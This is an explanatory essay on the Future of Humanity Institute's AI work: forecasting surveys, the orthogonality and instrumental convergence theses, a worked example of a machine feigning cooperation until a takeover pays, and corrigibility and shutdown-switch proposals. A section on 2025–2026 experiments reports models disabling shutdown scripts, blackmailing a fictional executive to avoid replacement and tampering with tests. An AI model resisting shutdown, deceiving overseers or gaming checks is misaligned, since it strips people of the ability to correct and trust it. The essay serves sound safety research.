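That was FHI's second poll on AI. The first, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), used forms handed out at the Winter Intelligence conference. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants estimated the years by which the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

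Thirty-five people replied, or about 41%. The median years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Individual answers for the 50% date ran from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The median respondent gave IBM's computer Watson a 64.5% chance of beating the best human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Watson won within weeks. This result is a poor guide to the respondents' skill at forecasting decades ahead, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was small and self-selected.

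*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a second, larger poll, conducted by online questionnaire among four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. It used a lower standard than the first poll, asking about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. The table gives the median years and the average probability that each group gave to an existential catastrophe if such machines were built.

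| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

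The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who sent 42% of the replies. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or 2050. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", including 28 people for the 90% date. The two groups most worried about catastrophe had attended conferences that Müller or FHI organised, while the two more technical groups were much less worried.

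The median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level machines, but the median among the most-cited authors was only 50%. Few expected a sudden jump, and the median chance of superintelligence within two years was 10%.

Results like these depend heavily on who is asked and how. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked a similar question with a changed definition and found a median date of 2057 for a 50% chance.

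Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The last three together produced most of the progress of the following decade, so the respondents had identified the main contributors but underestimated their importance.

### Were the experts worth asking?

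*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined past predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year.

They tested two jokes about the field. One is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, perhaps because they hope it will save them. The data did not support this. The other is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and predictions in that range were the most common.

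Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, where "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil therefore counted as an expert when he gave no reasons and as a non-expert when he explained himself. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

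When Armstrong compared the groups again, he found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups did differ, but these figures don't show which of them was right. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who expected AI soon may have been more likely to work on AGI.

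The paper also makes a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People tend to become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and soon learn how each turned out. Nobody predicting human-level AI had that kind of practice. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five well-known claims, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It again found experts overconfident, and concluded that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

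As of late 2026, the dates in FHI's polls look too late. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028. The median participant in the 2011 poll had given human-level machines a 10% chance by that year. Legg's standard is probably lower than the poll's, but the estimates still differ greatly.

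METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. This was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Its tasks are largely in software, so they cover only part of the work in "most human professions".

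### The 47% estimate

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was broad enough to include economics. In its best-known result, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many American jobs computers could take over, a question that had little to do with superintelligence.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne held a workshop with machine-learning researchers in Oxford. With the researchers' help, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each as fully automatable or not. They then took nine measures from an American government database that describes what each occupation requires. The measures covered three things they thought would be hard for computers: handling objects in awkward spaces, creativity, and dealing with other people. They trained a statistical model on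 the nine measures and the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

The 47% figure was Frey and Osborne's estimate of how many jobs could technically be automated, perhaps within a decade or two, but many people took it to mean that those jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne didn't try to predict how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Nor did they count the new jobs that technology might create. The figure is also less precise than it looks, because it rests on 70 judgements by a small group of people, which the model extended to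 the rest of the economy.

The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised a different objection in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They pointed out that people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues used surveys of what individual workers do, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%. Both estimates depend on judgments about which tasks computers can do, so the lower one could also become outdated.

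US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. That rules out the popular reading of the estimate, at least for its first 12 years, but not the claim about technical possibility. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well. They gave lorry drivers a 79% probability of automation, and software developers and writers about 4% each. In 2026 people still drove most lorries, while AI was writing a great deal of text and code.

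## Why did its papers say that superintelligence could be dangerous?

Two years before *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom published the core of its argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have a pointless goal, and that this goal would give it reasons to do things that harm people.

The worry was older than FHI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that was better than people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

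Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about how to build a "Friendly AI" since 2001. In his 2008 chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he warned against assuming that other minds resemble ours. He gave the example of old science-fiction magazines, which occasionally showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even machines with harmless goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. In 2010 David Chalmers set out Good's argument in numbered premises and discussed whether more intelligent machines would also have better values. Bostrom's paper separated the question of what goals a machine might have from the question of how it would pursue them, and answered each with a thesis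 precise enough for others to dispute.

### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes, where a mind's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.

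Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have to be good at finding ways to produce digits to count as intelligent in this sense, but it wouldn't have to evaluate whether the digits are worth having.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely a pi machine is. *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006) had said that the designers of a superintelligence would specify its original motivations. In 2012 Bostrom added that they might not find this easy, even if they knew how to build the intelligence.

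*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, criticizes people for defending the orthogonality thesis as a possibility and then using it as a prediction. Bostrom's paper gives some grounds for this criticism, because it concludes that a superintelligence that cares only about pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and a machine that cares only about pi is not the easiest thing to produce that way.

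Bostrom's main argument for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A chess program that looks for winning moves will look for losing ones if its programmer reverses the sign of the score. He also drew on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about morality without being motivated to act on any of them.

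But Bostrom didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might not work out what is right and do it, although many people expect that it would, because intelligence is different from full rationality. Even if every fully rational being must recognise moral truths and act on them, a superintelligence could lack that kind of rationality and still be very good at getting what it wants. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild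 pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

This reply protects the thesis partly by definition. It doesn't show that anyone could build a machine with the planning skill but not the moral insight. Armstrong tried to show this in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He admitted that the thesis is false if taken literally, and set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to use. He then argued that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals.

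His best argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a machine of human-level ability whose goal is to produce digits of pi. The machine queries the oracle about the result of each action it could take, then takes the one that would produce the most digits. Together, the two form a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible must explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its answers would be no use to a machine with that goal.

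Armstrong also asked what it would take for every superintelligence to end up with the same morality. Designers with other aims would try to prevent this, and all of them would have to fail, even those who foresaw the problem. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

He conceded that his arguments didn't prove the thesis for machines that people could actually build, though they made it more likely. When he posted *General purpose intelligence* online, he said he was writing mainly for philosophers and would be satisfied if his opponents began to argue for their position instead of assuming it.

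András Kornai, who spoke at FHI's AI conference in December 2012, started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that all agents must, to be consistent, respect each other's freedom and well-being. Gewirth reasoned that anyone who acts has to claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires, and so must grant the same right to every other agent. The first step is weak, because a machine built to calculate pi would need electricity and computers but wouldn't need to think it had a right to them.

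### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's other thesis is that certain instrumental goals would help an agent succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He gave five examples, and the pi machine has a reason to pursue each.

One goal that a superintelligence might adopt is self-preservation. A machine built to calculate digits of pi can't calculate any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. But an identical copy would calculate the digits just as well, so an agent that can easily copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.

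An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. If programmers changed the pi machine's goal to finding prime numbers, the world would end up with fewer digits of pi, which is bad by the machine's current goal. But an agent can sometimes gain by changing its goals. Suppose another machine will share its computers only with partners that value keeping promises for its own sake, and it can inspect their code to check. The pi machine might then give itself that value. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to care about the child in a way they don't yet.

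Better cognition usually helps too, because a cleverer machine will find faster methods of calculation. But thinking and learning take time and resources, and some knowledge is useless for a given goal. An agent with reliable advisers can leave much of the thinking to them. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example from nature. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

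With better technology, the pi machine could compute more digits with the same energy. It would still skip inventions that would use more resources than they yielded. Even an agent that ruled the world might avoid some technologies, such as weapons that rebels could use if its rule became unstable.

The last example is acquiring resources. With advanced technology, the pi machine could turn almost any matter into computers, and a single self-copying space probe could start converting other solar systems. A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the machine's only goal is to calculate the first million digits of pi, and when it finishes there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has made a mistake. One check might reduce the chance to one in a million and another to one in a billion, but the chance never reaches zero. If the machine has no other goal and checking has no downside,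 it will go on checking and acquire more computers to check with.

A small drawback would be enough to stop it from gathering more resources. An agent might also leave resources alone if it lacked the technology to use them, or if equally powerful rivals already held them. Bostrom admitted that rivals complicated his examples in ways nobody yet fully understood. He added that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could change what it had reason to do.

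### From digits of pi to catastrophe

If both theses are true, we can't assume that a superintelligence would care about people, and even a harmless-sounding goal could give it reasons to take what they need. People might try to switch the pi machine off, and their bodies and cities contain matter it could use. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would have no feelings about people either way, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

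Good behaviour would not be enough to show that such a machine was safe. Suppose it can calculate 10¹⁵ digits by cooperating with people and 10²⁰ by seizing the world's computers, but none if it tries to seize them and fails. It expects more digits from trying whenever its chance of success is above

10¹⁵ / 10²⁰ = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. It would do better still to cooperate until its chances were good. Bostrom warned that once circumstances favoured it, the machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

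The low threshold depends on the machine valuing every extra digit as much as the one before. If it valued a successful takeover only 1% more than cooperation, and failure at zero, it would need a 99% chance of success before trying.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that circulated from 2011 and appeared in a Cambridge handbook in 2014, explains why engineers couldn't check everything a superintelligent machine might do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. They knew only that its moves would tend towards winning. With a more general machine, engineers would likewise have to examine what it was trying to achieve.

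The chapter also covers more immediate problems. For example, a bank's lending software might turn down black applicants even though it has no data on race, because it has learned to use their addresses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted software with that kind of influence to be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate. They also considered what people might owe to machines, and argued that two beings that work the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon.

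The two theses are about motives, so the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that a machine could become strong enough to overcome human opposition. Good's intelligence explosion is one way to defend that premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the claim about motives is also incomplete. Power may help agents achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The pi machine has no such values, so how worrying the argument is depends on how closely real AI systems will resemble that machine.

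### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller, who had organised FHI's AI conferences with Bostrom, later criticised this argument. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say that to escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it, and that people with general intelligence can think about their goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed end.

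Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who argue that superintelligence could be dangerous expect such a program to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. To realise either of these things, it must consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

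Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the "wise fool problem". It is a strong objection to the idea of a superintelligence that can't understand ethics, but Bostrom's argument needs only a machine that isn't moved by ethics. The pi machine could ask whether there is anything better to do than calculate pi, but it could judge the answer only by the number of digits. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another one, and this can't happen to the pi machine because it has only one goal.

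They accept that the argument might hold if a machine could have moral insight without being motivated to act on it, but say its supporters would have to defend that as an extra premise. This is fair, because although the premise is easy to believe of a machine built to pursue one goal, it is harder to accept for one that has learned from people how to weigh many things.

### Would most agents seek power?

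In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Gallow assumes that we know nothing about Sia's desires, and so assigns a random value to every possible outcome. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. The test supports only one of Bostrom's five examples, keeping one's goals.

Suppose an agent called Sia can either keep her desires and then choose A or B, or change them in a way that will certainly lead her to choose A. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most, she has a two in three chance of keeping them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this example, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

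Gallow also finds that Sia would lean towards actions with more predictable results and towards actions that give her more choices later. The second tendency can work against self-preservation, even though the two sound alike. For example, if everyone who survives a round of Russian roulette can choose whether to play again, playing leads to more possible choices than walking away.

Random desires are a strange test of Bostrom's thesis, though. If Sia's values are random, we can't infer from her liking a world with a million digits of pi whether she would like one with two million. People rarely give machines goals like that. They usually want more of something, or want it sooner, and resources usually help with that.

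Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reached a result more favourable to Bostrom. In a simple version, a far-sighted agent can shut down for good or settle in any of *n* other states, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutting down is best only if it happens to have the highest reward, and the chance of that is

1 / (n + 1).

This is one in three with two other states, and 1% with 99. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

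Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and *V**(*s*, γ) is the most reward it can get from that state onwards. γ is how much the agent cares about the future, and E is the average over possible rewards. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. If it can choose freely between two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

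The general theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose one path offers all the options of another, or equivalent ones, and some more. Then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them to the states favour the path with more options as favour the other.

Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 9,900 harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep in different ways. If there are 99 states outside Dreamland, the highest reward will be inside it 99% of the time, so most agents would go there and stay. Either the danger has an easy technical fix, or a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

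Thorstad also points out that designers don't assign rewards at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and although swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, it doesn't follow that he was close to being one.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the result from perfect agents to many other ways of making decisions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward used to train them, which many may not do.

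*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim often has little predictive value unless we know what an agent wants. It has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the case that most worried Bostrom.

### AI models in 2025 and 2026

Tests of language models have given the convergence thesis some support. In experiments in 2025, some models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. Others blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, but a system that pursues almost any task has some reason to avoid interruption. Models have also cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests meant to check their work.

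But the researchers had designed several of these situations to leave few other ways to succeed, and the models often resisted shutdown less when given clearer instructions. The models may also have been imitating stories about AI from their training data. These experiments don't establish that any model has a lasting final goal, or that it would gather resources without limit.

The evidence on orthogonality is also mixed. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal counts against the fear that an AI will take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do, because a model can describe the right action and then take a different one.

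In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the same model to write insecure code without warning the user. It still conversed fluently, but it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and said that AI should enslave humans. As Bostrom would have expected, bad training had turned a capable model against people without making it incoherent. But the model learned a familiar kind of human villainy from the bad code, which is very different from a goal chosen at random from all possible goals.

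## What did the first papers propose for keeping superintelligence safe?

A machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off if it can't pursue its goal once it is off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed changing the machine's utility function to remove this reason. His paper is five pages long and never appeared in a journal. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, FHI issued technical reports when work was "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal.

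Another approach was to limit what the machine does. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "oracle AI", one that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

### Making an agent indifferent

Armstrong imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A clever AI would seize the detonator first. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would gain it nothing and could go wrong, so it would probably leave the detonator alone.

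Programmers could try to set the value of destruction by hand, but they would need to know how much the AI expected to gain by rebelling. If they knew that, they could simply make rebellion worthless to it. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to understand the AI's goals. Let *U* be its utility function and *X* an event such as being switched off. In every outcome where *X* happens, the programmers replace *U* with

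V = U − E(U | X) + E(U | not X).

Here E(U | X) is the average utility the AI expects if *X* happens, and E(U | not X) is the average if it doesn't. Outcomes without *X* keep their old values.

Suppose a machine's expected utility is 2 if people switch it off and 10 if they don't. The formula adds 10 − 2 = 8 to every outcome in which they switch it off. If there are two equally likely shutdown outcomes, worth 1 and 3, they become worth 9 and 11. Their average is 10, the same as for staying on, and the machine still ranks the better shutdown two units above the worse one.

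Now suppose there is a 50% chance that people will use the switch, and the machine can disable it at a cost of one unit. With the original utility function, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine disables it. With the new function, leaving it alone is worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9. The probability of a shutdown, *p*, no longer matters, because

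p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10.

Armstrong proved the general result that, until *X* is settled, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of *X*. In effect, it plans as if nobody will ever switch it off.

He cautioned that people probably couldn't work out the compensation, which has to be calculated separately for every possible history up to *X*, and that leaving the job to the AI could be dangerous. He also wanted *X* to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed, because if the AI became certain that *X* would happen, E(U | not X) would be an average over impossible outcomes, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI that rewrote its own code might find some reason to drop the correction.

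### An agent that doesn't care about its switch

Armstrong later co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which helped to show what was wrong with his idea. The paper defines an AI as corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Armstrong and his colleagues asked what utility function would suit an agent with a shutdown button. It should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only machines that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

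Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too large, the agent will want someone to press the button, and might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it. A reward that starts out right can also become too small, for example if the agent wins the lottery and has much more to lose from a shutdown.

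The indifference formula adjusts the reward as circumstances change, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that if nobody presses the button, the project is worth 10 without a stop function and 9.99 with one, because the function takes a little time to write. If somebody presses the button, machinery that can't stop will do damage worth −1,000. The formula adds 1,010 to bring that outcome back up to 10. The agent therefore values the unstoppable machinery at 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01.

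This follows from the formula's purpose, because an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to value anything that matters only if somebody presses it.

The version in *Corrigibility* can also reward an agent for actions that don't affect the outcome it cares about. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could first build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10. The formula assigns a press the same value, so building the arm is worth 10 even though it doesn't affect the coin. If the agent couldn't easily press the button itself, it might threaten to do damage after every bad outcome so that people would shut it down.

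Armstrong's original rule seems less open to this trick. Because it compensates for each history separately, it would compare a press after tails with no press after tails, which is worth nothing. However, once the arm exists, tails without a press is impossible, and the calculation divides by zero, as he had warned. A quantum measurement avoids the problem. But an off switch is useful because people decide when to press it, and a clever AI can influence people.

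Soares and colleagues report that a later version of Armstrong's method would make the agent care about stopping the machinery, but the agent would also act as if it had false beliefs and so accept bad bets. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define. An AI in charge of a half-finished building might endanger people nearby if it stopped work immediately, but dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the AI running for days. They conclude that the problem is "wide open".

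### From indifference to interruption

In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind worked on the narrower problem of how to keep interruptions from distorting what a machine learns. Suppose a robot earns 6 points a day for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for carrying them outdoors, but on half the days it rains and someone has to stop it before it earns anything outdoors. It averages 5 points outdoors, so an ordinary learner might learn to stay inside, or to avoid the person who keeps stopping it.

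Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in how the robot behaves. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, estimate an action's value by assuming the robot will act as well as it can afterwards. Such a robot can keep valuing outdoor work at 10 even though people regularly stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (described below) notes that the result requires some limits on how often interruptions occur. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only certain algorithms and holds only in the long run, so it doesn't show that a deployed AI will accept interruption.

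The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats shutdown as an engineering problem for decision theorists. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem modest will often interfere with the button, even to their own detriment. *The Law of Stop* (2026) stresses an awkward part of this result, that patience and the ability to tell options apart make an agent more useful but can also give it more reason to interfere.

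Thornley proposes giving the agent gaps in its preferences. A person may have no preference between becoming a doctor and a musician, and an extra £100 a year for the musician wouldn't settle the choice. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra £1 would settle it. Thornley's agent has such a gap between running for a short time and running for a long time, so it has no reason to give anything up to change how long it runs. This is more robust than Armstrong's exact balance, which any small advantage can upset. No one has yet shown that developers can train a capable system to have such preferences and keep them.

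*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an agent should always avoid causing its own shutdown. If an AI saw that its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, people would presumably want it to ask them to turn it off. *The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on limits outside the AI that don't need its cooperation. Researchers have also begun to test real systems more widely. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to insert shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary tasks and see how models respond.

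### Learning what to value

Indifference can also let people replace an AI's goal instead of stopping it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that changes the AI from one utility function to another, and calls this the most basic form of value learning. Daniel Dewey had proposed a more ambitious form in *Learning What to Value* (2011), published the year before he joined FHI. In his design, the machine starts out unsure which utility function is the right one, and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It then chooses the action with the highest average score:

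value of an action = P(U₁) × E(U₁) + P(U₂) × E(U₂) + …

Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that people want a forest cleared for farming and a 40% chance that they want to keep it. Clearing the forest scores 10 if they want farmland and −20 if they don't, for an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking them first scores 3 either way, so the machine asks.

Designers no longer have to write down everything people care about, but they still have to tell the machine what counts as evidence about it. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist being turned off while it was drugging them. Its uncertainty about which drug to use would not make it doubt the mistaken instruction.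 *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from people's corrections may have a reason to manipulate them into giving corrections that make its goal easier to reach.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues used uncertainty about goals to solve the shutdown problem directly. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If it waits for an owner who knows which it is, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, and the average is

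0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

So the robot wants its owner to have the switch. Unlike Armstrong's agent, it has a reason to keep the switch working.

This depends on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.8, and the robot does better by going ahead without her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar criticism of both this approach and indifference. If an agent is exactly indifferent, the theory doesn't determine which option it will choose, and a small disadvantage to either option can decide whether it avoids the button.

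### Racing to build the first AI

A good method for making AI safe is of little use if developers think they don't have time to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can move faster by being less careful. A journal published a version in 2016.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

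Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by going just below *s* − *D*, and would then get about *s* − *D*. By letting the leader win, the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore keeps its place only if

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ D/e.

In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the teams' enmity, *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the rival could get just under 0.4 by overtaking, more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by holding back.

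The teams in this model judge the danger correctly, unlike people in the unilateralist's curse. They know the risk is 60%, but no team can do better by being careful on its own.

More enmity raises the risk of disaster. If enmity (*e*) rises from 0.5 to 1, the same leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead among five teams than between two.

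The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't even know that. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

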